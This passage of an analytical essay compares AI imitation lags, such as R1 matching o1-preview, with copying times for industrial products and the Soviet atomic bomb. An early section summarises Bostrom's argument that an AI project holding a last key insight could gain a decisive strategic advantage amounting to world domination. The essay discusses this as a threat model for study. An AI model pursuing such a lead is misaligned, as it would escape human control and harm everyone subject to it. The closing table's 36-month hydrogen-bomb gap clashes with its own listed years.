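# How fast rivals copy AI capabilities, compared with how long physical inventions took to copy

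## What an imitation lag is and how it is measured

An imitation lag is the time between a first developer showing a new capability or product and a rival matching it. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, a lag of a little over four years. OpenAI released the AI model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched its scores on several tests on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis by the makers of an AI test called WeirdML, puts that lag at about 4.3 months. Rivals have lately matched AI capabilities in months, while many famous physical inventions took years to copy. Some of that difference may come from how people measure the lags.

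### The missing-piece argument

Much of the interest in these lags comes from an argument about sudden jumps. Suppose a technology needs ten components and does nothing useful with nine. Whoever finds the tenth goes from nothing to a working machine in one step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this idea to AI in his book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* (2014) summarises his model, in which a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. Recalcitrance could be very low if researchers found one last key insight when much else was ready, and the same effort would then produce much faster growth. If only one project had the insight for long enough, it might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world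 domination.

People disagree about whether AI will jump like this. A commenter on the same post granted that a key insight could come late, but thought this rarely happens at a large scale and saw nothing in the argument specific to intelligence. Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will usually have built the worse version first. The fullest check against history is AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities). It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Computer chess jumped by a bit over five years of progress in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified around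 five, including nuclear weapons, but had not finished its search.

The speed of copying matters whoever is right about that. In computer chess, a rival who copied nothing and kept to the old pace would have needed those five years to catch up, while one who could copy the advance in six months would have caught up four and a half years sooner. The size of the jump limits how long the finder stays alone, and a short imitation lag reduces that time. The missing-piece story gives a reason to expect short lags, since rivals may well have the other nine components already. The lag then depends on how easily they can get the last one.

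### How a capability reaches a rival

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service, if at all. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the developer cannot take an open-weight model back or make sure that users adopt later fixes. Both o1-preview (closed) and R1 (open-weight) are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

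A rival who can buy a product can reverse engineer it, taking it apart to work out how it was made. Outsiders can't take apart a closed model, but they can train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Some of what engineers learn is in neither the product nor the published papers, such as which settings ruin a training run or how a good weld looks. This tacit knowledge spreads mostly when the people who have it move.

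The length of an imitation lag depends a good deal on whether a rival has alternative routes or must complete several necessary steps. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups need to find a substitute for an AI model that its developer holds back. The routes include independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and somebody else's release of a comparable model. The rival gets its substitute through whichever route works first. If the routes are independent and each has a constant yearly rate of success, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the expected wait in years is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …). For example, if two routes would each take two years on average (λ = 0.5), the expected wait with both available is one year.

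While extra routes can only shorten the wait, extra necessary steps can only lengthen it. Steps that a rival can carry out at the same time take as long as the slowest of them, and the times for steps that must follow one another add up. Having five ways to learn a recipe does little to shorten the wait if the rival then has to spend four years building the factory. These effects don't depend on the constant-chance assumption, which is crude because it implies that a team one year into the work is no closer to finishing than on its first day.

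### Three clocks

People who say that a rival "caught up" may be measuring any of three lags. The working-copy lag is the time from the first working example to the first working copy. The commercial lag is the time from a product's launch to the launch of the first competing product. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measures this lag for 46 major product innovations. The score lag is the time from when a developer first reaches a given score on a test to when a rival first matches it. Most of the recent figures for AI are score lags.

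An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A company called Alder builds software that designs circuit boards. The software first works on 1 March 2030, but Alder tells nobody. On 1 September 2030 Alder publishes a score of 70% on a public set of design problems, and on 1 January 2031 it puts the software on sale. Its rival Birch reads about the score, tunes a program to that kind of problem, and publishes its own score of 70% on 1 January 2031. Birch's program fails on the boards that customers want. Birch first has a system that can handle those boards on 1 June 2031, and starts selling it on 1 December 2031.

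| Clock | Starts with Alder | Stops with Birch | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy | 1 March 2030 | 1 June 2031 | 15 months |
| Commercial | 1 January 2031 | 1 December 2031 | 11 months |
| Score | 1 September 2030 | 1 January 2031 | 4 months |

None of these figures is wrong. A government worried about a weapon would want the first, and Alder's investors would want the second. But comparing a lag from one clock with a lag from another is misleading, and the pair of figures that opens this subject does that. The four years for the atomic bomb come from the working-copy clock, and the 4.3 months for R1 come from the score clock. Copying is probably far faster in AI, but the ratio between those two numbers doesn't measure how much faster.

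### Looking backward and looking forward

Even on the score clock alone, "how far behind is Birch?" has two meanings. Suppose that Alder's improved version scores 80% on 1 January 2031, the day Birch reaches 70%. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. Alder was at 70% in September 2030, so this gap is four months. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which nobody knows on 1 January. If Birch reaches 80% on 1 October 2031, the forward-looking gap will have been nine months, more than twice the backward-looking gap.

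People usually care about the forward-looking gap, but only the backward-looking gap can be measured from today's data, because it doesn't depend on future events. Averaging the follower's lags on the leader's recent advances makes the problem worse. For scores the leader first reached in the past six months, the average can include only those the follower has already matched. Every lag in the average is therefore under six months, however badly the follower is doing on the rest.

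The simplest way to compute a backward-looking gap is to subtract one date from another. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with a composite index of hard tests. For an open-weight model released on date D with index score S, the gap is D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had scored 60 by then, and the 3.4-month gap doesn't measure how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score.

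*How far behind are open models?* uses a series of thresholds instead, spaced five percentage points apart on most tests. The lag at each threshold runs from when a closed model first crosses it to when an open-weight model does, and is assigned to the date of the open-weight release. The two methods can give different lags for the same model. Suppose closed models crossed 45% ten months ago, 50% seven months ago and 55% four months ago, and an open-weight model now jumps from 40% to 55%. Subtraction gives a lag of four months, while the thresholds give lags of ten, seven and four months, an average of seven. When a reader of the analysis asked how the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on one test, the explanation was that the model was less far behind than that but had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months. The threshold method measures how long the leaders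 kept an advantage before losing it, which is arguably more useful for the missing-piece argument.

### What distorts the figures

Developers don't always reveal a capability as soon as it works. Alder kept its software private for six months, so outsiders who measured the working-copy lag from the September announcement would have counted nine months to Birch's first real system instead of the true 15. Followers can also keep their work private, which makes the lag look longer. The lag that outsiders see equals the true lag, minus the time the leader kept quiet, plus the time the follower did. The errors cancel if both wait equally long, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

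The choice of cases is a bigger problem for any comparison across history. When a dozen firms copy a device within weeks, there is no lone pioneer to write about, so a list of well-known physical inventions probably overrepresents slow copies. Well-known AI cases may overrepresent fast ones, since a rival who matches a leader in four months makes news and one who takes two years mostly doesn't. Comparing a handful of memorable cases from each side would then exaggerate the difference between AI and physical inventions.

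Inventions that nobody has copied yet cause a related problem, because they have no lag to average. Suppose rivals copied four inventions after one, two, two and three years, and have failed to copy a fifth for twelve. The average lag for the four copied inventions is two years. Including the fifth at twelve years raises the average to four, which is still too low because rivals haven't copied it yet. A summary has to include the number of uncopied inventions as well as how long the completed copies took.

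Then there are the tests themselves. In *How far behind are open models?* the gap on private tests, whose questions are not public, is nearly twice the gap on public ones. The explanation offered there is that developers of open-weight models train towards the public tests, or fail to filter the questions out of their training data. That seems likely, though several flaws could also make the private figure too long:

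- To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose set-ups sometimes make a model perform slightly worse.
- The first model to cross a threshold tends to be one that got a bit lucky, and testers usually run more closed models, which gives the closed side more chances at luck.
- OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and has access to most of its problems.

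No test covers every model, so someone has to judge whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold sooner. The measured lag also depends on which skill is tested. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag of open-weight models at four months on its general index in the first part of 2026, while its *Open-weight models* lists an October finding of six to seven months for cyber skills.

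Finally, a rival can match a score without matching the method behind it. Birch did this in January 2031 with a program that was useless to customers. Real cases are rarely that clear-cut, but R1's scores alone could not show whether DeepSeek had found OpenAI's method or a different one, or how well DeepSeek would follow the next advance. Commey handles this by requiring only an adequate substitute, and what counts as adequate depends on the task. One model may be an adequate substitute for another at finding weaknesses in software but not at breaking into a network unaided, so a rival can catch up on the first task while still lagging on the second.

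## Industrial products from 1887 to 1986

Trade directories list who sold what, which makes it fairly easy to measure how long American manufacturers took to start selling copies of one another's products. Among the 46 innovations that Agarwal and Gort examined, the average lag fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

### From 33 years to 3.4

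Poletti, Engelland and Ling report in *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times* that the launch and entry dates came from the Thomas Register, a yearly directory of American manufacturers. Successive editions show which firms offered a product each year and when the pioneer's first competitor entered. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, used the same directory for a related set of 33 products, including phonograph records, outboard motors, electric shavers, jet engines and video cassette recorders. These examples suggest what this research counts as a major product.

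Dates from a yearly directory are precise only to the year. This hardly affects a lag of 33 years, but it matters for one of 3.4 years. A rival who followed within months could appear in the same edition as the pioneer.

The wait for the first competitors also varies greatly from product to product, as Gort and Konakayama (1978) noted in *A Model of Diffusion in the Production of an Innovation*. In *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms*, Agarwal and Gort (1996) found that the opening stage of a market, with at most a few sellers, lasted an average of 9.8 years across 25 products. A few very slow products raised that average above the median of seven years.

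Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the fall in the lag to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which cut a pioneer's cost advantage over newcomers. Growing markets also helped. Their 1996 paper describes how knowledge spreads as a single market matures. At first, a firm learns mainly by making the product. Later, its rivals can read trade and professional journals and hire technicians and managers who have done the work elsewhere. Better journals and a larger pool of experienced staff could plausibly have had the same effect across the whole economy over a century.

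The early figure of 33 years is best read as an upper limit on how long it took to learn to copy a product such as the phonograph record. The commercial lag ends when some firm is both able and willing to compete. A firm that could have copied a product in two years might have waited thirty because the market was still too small to share or because a patent blocked it from selling a copy.

### Which products get counted

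Poletti and colleagues object that Agarwal and Gort used hindsight to pick products that had turned out to be important. The sample included patented drugs but no food, drink or household cleaners, and the final average came from only five products.

To avoid this, Poletti and colleagues went through every new-product announcement in the *Wall Street Journal* from 1985 to 2004. Three researchers kept the 630 products they all judged new to the world, then searched newspapers, databases and trade journals for the first rival to announce an identical or imitative product. For the 48 innovations from 1985 and 1986, the average lag was 382 days, less than a third of the 3.4 years in the older study. By 2004 the average had fallen to 171 days.

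Much of this big difference probably comes from the choice of products, since the two studies cover periods that nearly meet. Food and drink made up about a third of the products that attracted a rival in the newer sample. Poletti and colleagues left out drugs and cars, because publicity before launch made the starting date hard to determine, and they timed announcements rather than sales. Their averages also leave out the third of products that no rival ever copied. Oddly, the longest lag they report is 625 days, so a product in this sample either had a rival within 21 months or never had one. The search probably missed some slow imitators, in which case the averages are too low.

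They also conclude that the lag kept falling at the old rate, since their regression and the one by Agarwal and Gort both give a slope of about −0.03 a year. But the two slopes can hardly be in the same units. A fall of 0.03 years per year would have shortened the older average lag by three years in a century, whereas it actually fell by nearly thirty. The older slope makes sense only as a percentage. At 2.9% a year, a lag of 33 years shrinks to 3.4 after about 76 years, roughly the time from 1900 to the middle of the 1967–86 period. The newer slope is in years, or 11 days a year. That was about 3% of the lag in 1985 and over 6% by 2004, so in percentage terms the lag was shrinking faster than before.

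### What research managers estimated

Directories and newspapers record when a rival arrived, but not how long it took to copy the product after deciding to. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers in 130 American industries to estimate how long a firm would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant impact on the market. They asked what was typical of each manager's industry rather than the manager's own firm, partly because people are more willing to answer when they aren't revealing their own company's practices.

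For new products, the table shows how many of the 129 industries had a median answer in each range.

| New product | Under 6 months | 6 months to 1 year | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 5 years | Over 5 years | Timely copy not possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 2 | 6 | 64 | 40 | 8 | 9 |
| Major, unpatented | 3 | 22 | 89 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Typical, patented | 5 | 39 | 72 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
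| Typical, unpatented | 18 | 67 | 39 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Respondents in 64 industries said a major patented product took one to three years to copy, and those in another 40 said three to five. For a typical unpatented product, respondents in 85 industries said a year or less. New production processes mostly took slightly longer to copy than new products, but the pattern was similar.

Harabi's *Innovation versus Imitation* reports similar answers from a 1988 survey of 358 Swiss firms in 127 industries. The median time to copy a major innovation was about two years if it was patented and 16 months if it wasn't. For a typical innovation, the median was 18 months with a patent and 10 months without one.

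Some evidence from actual products can be compared with these estimates. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) studied 48 product innovations by American firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Rivals imitated about 60% of the patented ones within four years, according to the summary in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021). If the chance of imitation was the same every year, half of the patented products would have had an imitator within about three years. That fits the American survey quite well, since the middle industry's estimate for major patented products is near the top of the one-to-three-year range.

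Rivals spend part of this time finding out what there is to copy. Mansfield (1985) surveyed 100 American firms about how quickly such information leaked. Rivals knew of a major research decision within 18 months in more than half of cases (reported in Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen). They usually took six to twelve months to learn how a new product worked in all but one of ten industries (reported in Levin and colleagues).

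Six to twelve months is also the most common estimate for copying a typical unpatented product, so a rival who knew how such a product worked apparently had little left to do. For a major product, however, rivals could learn how it worked within a year and still need another year or two of engineering to make a version that mattered in the market. This split between learning and engineering time is rough, because the two surveys may measure from slightly different starting points.

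### How rivals learned

Levin and colleagues also asked the managers to rate seven ways of learning about a competitor's technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Reverse engineering | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Licensing | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
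| Patent documents | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Conversations with the rival's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Independent research ranks first, which is a bit surprising because it sounds like the opposite of copying. One manager who tested the questionnaire explained that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's own research in other areas. Firms also learn from a rival's success that the thing can be done, and a competent team can often do it with only that knowledge.

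Reverse engineering scores 4.8 for products but only 4.1 for processes, probably because a firm can buy a rival's product and study it but can't easily examine the rival's factory.

The averages hide differences between industries. Levin and colleagues grouped industries by how they learned about new processes. The largest group, with 68 industries, relied mostly on licensing and independent research, and rated hiring a rival's researchers only 3.7. Another group of 43 industries rated such hiring 5.1, higher than any other method, and rated conversations with the rival's employees 4.8. Tacit knowledge presumably mattered more in this second group. AI laboratories also hire from one another.

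Copying was still expensive, even with so many routes available. In 58 of 127 industries, respondents estimated that duplicating a major unpatented product would cost 51% to 75% of the innovator's research and development spending, and in another 40 they estimated 76% to 100%. The Swiss firms in Harabi's study put the figure at about 50%. The typical American industry had only three to five firms able to duplicate a major innovation and six to ten able to duplicate an ordinary one. The Swiss median for a major innovation was three.

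These costs count against the missing-piece story, at least for ordinary industry. If the story were right, a rival who learned the missing idea would have avoided most of the original expense. In many industries, copiers apparently saved between a quarter and a half of it, and sometimes less, so they had to redo most of the work. A missing piece could still exist among the exceptions. In five of the 127 industries, copying even a major unpatented product was expected to cost less than a quarter of the original outlay.

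There is also some evidence that followers can adopt fundamental innovations fairly easily, while later refinements are harder to imitate. Agarwal and Gort's 1996 paper draws on earlier work by Gort and Klepper, who found that fundamental innovations tend to come early in a market's life, often from outside the firms already in it. Later refinements more often grow out of knowledge that a firm keeps to itself. This evidence may not contradict the managers' view that major innovations take longer to copy than typical ones, because a fundamental idea can be easy to understand and still take a lot of work to build.

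### What a patent added

In the Swiss survey, a patent added about eight months to the copying time for both major and typical innovations. American respondents also expected patents to slow copying. In 15 of the 129 industries, they thought rivals would take more than three years to copy an unpatented major product or could not copy it in time. For a patented major product, they thought so in 57 industries.

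Even so, most managers didn't regard patents as their best protection. On the same seven-point scale, they rated patents 4.3 for preventing duplication of a new product, compared with 5.4 for being ahead and 5.6 for sales and service. The main weakness of patents was that competitors could legally "invent around" them by reaching the same result another way.

Drugs were the main exception, with a rating of 6.5. Levin and colleagues think this is because a court can easily tell whether two molecules are identical, but finds it much harder to tell whether two parts of a complicated machine do the same job in substantially the same way. They estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying a major product by 40 percentage points of the original development cost in drugs, 30 in chemicals and only 7 to 15 in electronics, which fits this explanation. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner had found 30,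 20 and 7 for the same three fields.

A patent can also help the copier, because the applicant has to publish how the invention works. Respondents in between two and fourteen industries, depending on the kind of innovation, said that patents made copying cheaper or quicker. This seems to be unusual. In a survey of small and medium-sized Belgian firms, Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen found that firms with more patents faced less imitation, and that patenting had no significant effect on whether their research decisions leaked to competitors.

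Some products were hard to copy with or without a patent. Makers of guided missiles, food-processing machinery and electric welding equipment rated patents as fairly ineffective but still rated the cost of duplication as very high. This is probably because a machine with many interacting parts is expensive to take apart, and a patent adds little to that difficulty.

### How far to trust the estimates

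When the American survey came out, the economist Zvi Griliches pointed out that a seven-point scale has no fixed meaning, since one manager's five may be another's four or six. He found that answers about the value of moving quickly down the learning curve differed between industries no more than chance would produce, though answers about patents differed much more clearly. The same caution applies to the ratings of the ways to learn. For products, independent research scored less than 0.2 points above reverse engineering, which is too small a gap to rely on, and hiring and publications scored about the same as each other. It is safer to say that all the main ways to learn were useful and that talking to a rival's employees was the least useful on average.

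Months and years mean the same thing to everybody, but people may not know how long copying took. When Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen tested their questions in interviews, firms could easily say whether rivals had learned of their research or imitated the results, but struggled to estimate even roughly how quickly the knowledge had spread. Most of the analysis therefore ignores timing. Research managers at large American companies may have known more, but they were describing a typical case, and nobody checked their answers against a record of real copies.

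The survey also had five or more respondents in only 45 of the 130 industries. Levin and colleagues drew their sample from publicly traded companies, so they heard little from start-ups. As the economist Richard Gilbert noted, the survey also missed firms that had tried and failed to enter a market. The range from one to three years is wide enough to hide a good deal of variation.

Still, managers on both sides of the Atlantic agreed that major innovations take longer to copy than typical ones and that patents lengthen the delay, and the Mansfield work on actual products gives times of the same order. The managers' answers are therefore precise enough to tell ten months from three years, but not to tell four months from eight or to say how long any particular invention took to copy.

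### Years against months

For early inventions, the contrast between years for physical goods and months for AI holds despite all these doubts. Even if rivals needed only a tenth of the 33-year average to become able to copy a product, that would be more than three years, compared with about 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1.

It also holds for major inventions in the 1980s. Managers in only three of the 129 industries thought a rival could duplicate a major unpatented product in under six months, and those in only 25 thought a year would be enough. The row for major unpatented products is probably the fairest one in the table to compare with a new kind of AI model, assuming that such a model is a major innovation and that patents do little to stop copying. The match isn't exact, because the managers were thinking of a copy that would affect the market, while R1's lag comes from test scores.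 Allowing for this difference might add some months to the AI figure, but it would have to triple to reach even the bottom of the range that managers in most industries chose.

The contrast is much weaker for ordinary products. In two-thirds of the American industries, respondents thought a rival could copy a typical unpatented product within a year, and in 18 of them the estimate was under six months. By 2004, the average wait between announcements in the newspaper study was 171 days, or about five and a half months. Early software was also copied quickly. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program that ordinary users found easy to use, came out in May 1979, and its first competitor, SuperCalc, followed nine months later, according to Poletti and colleagues.

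Companies were copying each other's products within months before AI developers began doing so. R1 is unusual because it matched a rival's major advance about as quickly as companies in 2004 responded to each other's new foods and detergents.

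## The atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949

*How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, dates the first American atomic test to 16 July 1945 and the first Soviet test to 29 August 1949, which makes the lag to a working copy 49 months. By October 1945 a spy had sent Moscow a very detailed description of the American bomb, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). The Soviet Union still needed almost four more years, mostly to find uranium and build the plants that turned it into bomb material.

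### Where the 49 months went

The historian David Holloway wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, the first attempt at a full history of the Soviet bomb project. The dates he gives in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) divide the project into three periods.

| Period | Length | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| July to August 1945 | 1 month | Deciding to make the bomb the state's first priority |
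| August 1945 to December 1946 | 16 months | Finding uranium and starting an experimental reactor |
| December 1946 to August 1949 | 32 months | Building plants and producing plutonium for the first bomb |

The single month for the decision is a bit misleading, because Soviet leaders had known about the bomb for years. In the autumn of 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow the findings of the MAUD report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb could be built within a few years. Nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the information. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it. By early 1945 it still had only perhaps 1,000 people. The crash programme began on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

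The MAUD report stalled in Washington too. Ord recounts that the head of the American uranium committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists, and there it stayed until a visiting physicist from the British programme came to find out why nobody had replied. The Manhattan Project, the full-scale American effort, began in September 1942 and tested a bomb in just under three years, while the Soviet crash programme took four years even though it was copying.

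Uranium explains part of the difference. The Americans had a supply from the Belgian Congo, while in August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where its uranium would come from. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had worked hard to keep uranium from the Soviets. By Gordin's account, he had cornered 97% of the world's known supply. American troops also removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to pass to Soviet control. But a Soviet team found another 100 tons hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year on the first reactor. If he was right, the 16 months in the table would otherwise have been about 28. Prospectors found large deposits in East Germany in 1946, and the shortage eventually ended because uranium turned out to be fairly common.

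The production plants took the Soviet project the longest. In 1951 the project had over 600,000 people, according to official figures that Holloway cited to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. About half were mining or prospecting for uranium and over 200,000 worked in construction, which left about 100,000 for the weapons laboratory and the production plants together. Many of the labourers were prisoners from the camps. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, but trouble with plutonium production forced his team to shut down a reactor, and the uranium enrichment plants did even worse. The 1949 test was about two years behind the Soviet schedule, though it still came early enough to shock Americans.

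Designing the bomb probably added little to the total time, because the weapons laboratory, which opened in the spring of 1946, worked while others built the plants. Its head, Yulii Khariton, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to be quick. They would have tested a uranium bomb first if they had had highly enriched uranium, but the Soviet Union produced none until 1951. The supply of material therefore determined which bomb they tested first, and most likely when they tested it.

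### What the Soviet Union got for free

The easiest thing for a follower to get is proof that the goal is possible. Ord calls this "a single bit of information", but explains why it mattered so much to governments. Before Hiroshima, a government had to commit money to a bomb without knowing how much would be enough, and if it stopped short, it lost everything it had spent. An early estimate in the MAUD report put the cost of a uranium plant at $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that. After Hiroshima, any government knew that a big enough effort would succeed.

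The Soviet reaction is good evidence that proof of a working bomb mattered. In May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin to expand the project, but only by about 400 people at Kurchatov's laboratory. They already had years of intelligence reports, and Soviet intelligence knew that an American test was coming in July. By January 1946, Stalin was telling Kurchatov to spare no expense. Proof wasn't the only cause. The end of the war freed people and money, and Stalin had a new reason to want a bomb because he expected the United States to use its monopoly to shape the peace. Still, the modest request in May suggests that peace in Europe alone would not have produced a crash programme.

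Once a country uses a weapon, it can't hide that the weapon is feasible. Even the attempt to hide the American programme revealed something about it. In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that well-known scientists had stopped publishing in American journals, and guessed that their work had become secret.

The American government published the Smyth Report, an account of the project, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had commissioned it because he expected scientists to talk once they went home, and he wanted to make clear what they could discuss and what would get them prosecuted. It covered the production of bomb material in general terms and left out key design details. Ord thinks that it would have helped most countries a lot but that the Soviet Union learned little from it, since Soviet spies had already reported much of its content. It mainly confirmed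 that their reports were true. One of the most useful parts was a sentence that the censors removed from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, and the deletion alerted them to a problem with reactors that they might otherwise have overlooked.

The spies supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages, by one Soviet estimate. Two of the most valuable reports came in March 1943. One corrected a Soviet mistake by showing that a reactor could run on ordinary, unenriched uranium. The other showed that such a reactor would produce plutonium, which could also fuel a bomb. Soviet physicists had missed this route. Kurchatov wrote that the intelligence let the project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" (quoted from Holloway's book in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb*, 1995).

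Using stolen knowledge took the Soviets longer than one might expect. Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where the knowledge came from, so he steered them in meetings towards promising ideas, which they credited to his intuition, and let them do the research again. Beria continued to distrust both the spies and the scientists, and when Kurchatov's team started the experimental reactor in front of him, he asked how he could be sure it was really running.

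### How much time the spies saved

Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union are between one and three years. Ord reports a common range of one to two years and notes that the historian Richard Rhodes favours two. A report from the Federation of American Scientists also includes estimates of about two years. According to Carnegie Quarterly's description of Holloway's book, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, between 16 months and a little over three years later than it did. On these figures, the lag without spying would have been about 5 to 7.5 years.

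The disagreement is largely about what else would have delayed the project. Rhodes bases his two-year estimate mainly on plutonium. Without spies, the Soviet Union would have learned of the plutonium route from American announcements in August 1945 rather than in March 1943. But the Soviet project was tiny in those years, with about 20 scientists in 1943, and it had almost no uranium, so learning of the route 29 months earlier may have brought the first Soviet test forward by much less.

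Holloway gives more credit to Soviet physicists, who he thinks could have made a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly. The country had a strong community of nuclear physicists before the war, and they had begun working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction when the German invasion interrupted them. Many Soviet scientists who worked on the bomb sincerely believed the work was their own, and those who had worked on it learned how much had come from spies only when the archives opened.

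The record of the spying is also incomplete. For decades historians credited three spies inside the Manhattan Project with speeding up the Soviet bomb. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that two historians identified a fourth, an engineer named Oscar Seborer. His information would add to the time the Soviets saved only if it was new to them, and much of it may have just confirmed what the other spies sent.

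The timetable suggests that uranium supply and plant construction limited the speed of the Soviet program after 1945. If so, the lower estimates of the time saved by intelligence seem more likely, because design documents couldn't shorten the wait for plutonium. Intelligence could still have saved a good deal of time by helping Soviet engineers choose which plants to build, since building a large plant of the wrong kind would have delayed them by years.

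### Which steps were hard

All five major powers that Ord studied (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan) worked on atomic weapons during the Second World War. He uses their efforts to judge how hard each step was. Almost every major power could complete the easy steps in less than a year each. Some powers failed at the medium steps or lost years on them. The hard steps each took the best people in the world about a year of concerted effort, and the extreme steps needed either many years of worldwide research or the largest industrial project ever undertaken.

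| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Discovering fission, the splitting of the atom | Physicists had been causing it for four years before anyone understood it |
| Seeing that fission could start a chain reaction | Three groups saw it independently within about a week |
| Winning major political support | Only the United States managed it during the war |
| Obtaining natural uranium | Fairly easy for most powers, but not for the Soviet Union or Japan |
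| Choosing a material to control the reactor's neutrons | Britain and Germany both mismeasured graphite and rejected it |
| Enriching uranium | It took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget |
| Designing the plutonium bomb | It was exceptionally difficult and depended on a few experts |

Some of these steps were alternatives, because a country needed enriched uranium or plutonium, but not both. The Americans pursued both at once and used the two resulting bombs within three days of each other. The Soviet Union also pursued both, which saved it well over a year because its plutonium was ready in 1949 and its enriched uranium wasn't.

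Fission is the closest example in this history of a single missing idea holding back an invention. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered it in December 1938 and published almost immediately, so every country got the most important idea at the same time. Germany had a secret project by the end of April 1939. Even with that idea, the United States needed six and a half years after the discovery, and $1.8 billion, to build a bomb.

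The graphite mistake shows how much a small fact can matter. The Americans told the British that their measurement was wrong. The Germans never found out about the mistake and relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Although they would still have had to do the construction, a correct graphite measurement would have given the Germans another way to build a reactor.

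Ord separates steps that need insight from steps that need "grind", meaning steady progress bought with money and labour. Scientific work made up only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while construction made up about two-thirds. He warns that these figures understate the importance of insight, because money couldn't quickly produce more first-rate physicists. That is true for the first country to build a bomb, but a follower can get much of the insight from journals and spies, and still has to build its own factories. Most of the insight had reached Moscow within three months of the American test, but the grind took until 1949.

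In September 1945, Groves estimated that the Soviet Union would need three years to solve the scientific problems and five years of major effort to solve the industrial ones. Two months later he told the Senate that it would probably take 20 years. Many physicists guessed about five years, because they considered their Soviet colleagues perfectly competent. As late as September 1948, American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would probably come in mid-1953. Gordin argues that Groves was right about what would slow the Soviet Union down, but failed to allow for Stalin's power to make a ruined economy build the bomb at the expense of everything else.

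### Later bombs and other races

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By calendar year, they were seven, 15 and 19 years behind the United States. Britain had been ahead of the Americans in theory in 1941, and its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Yet it finished three years after the Soviet Union, which had to steal much of what the British already knew. The difference was presumably in how much each country was willing and able to spend.

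The French and Chinese figures are less useful for judging how long copying takes, because they include the years before either country seriously tried. A better guide is Gordin's observation that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years by his count. This is true even though every later country knew a bomb was possible and had the Smyth Report to read.

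Other military and space technologies spread between the superpowers much more quickly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six races to see how far ahead a leading AI project might get, and whether its lead could be a decisive strategic advantage. The gaps ranged from one month to five years. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives the range as "a few months to a few years".

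| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic (fission) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
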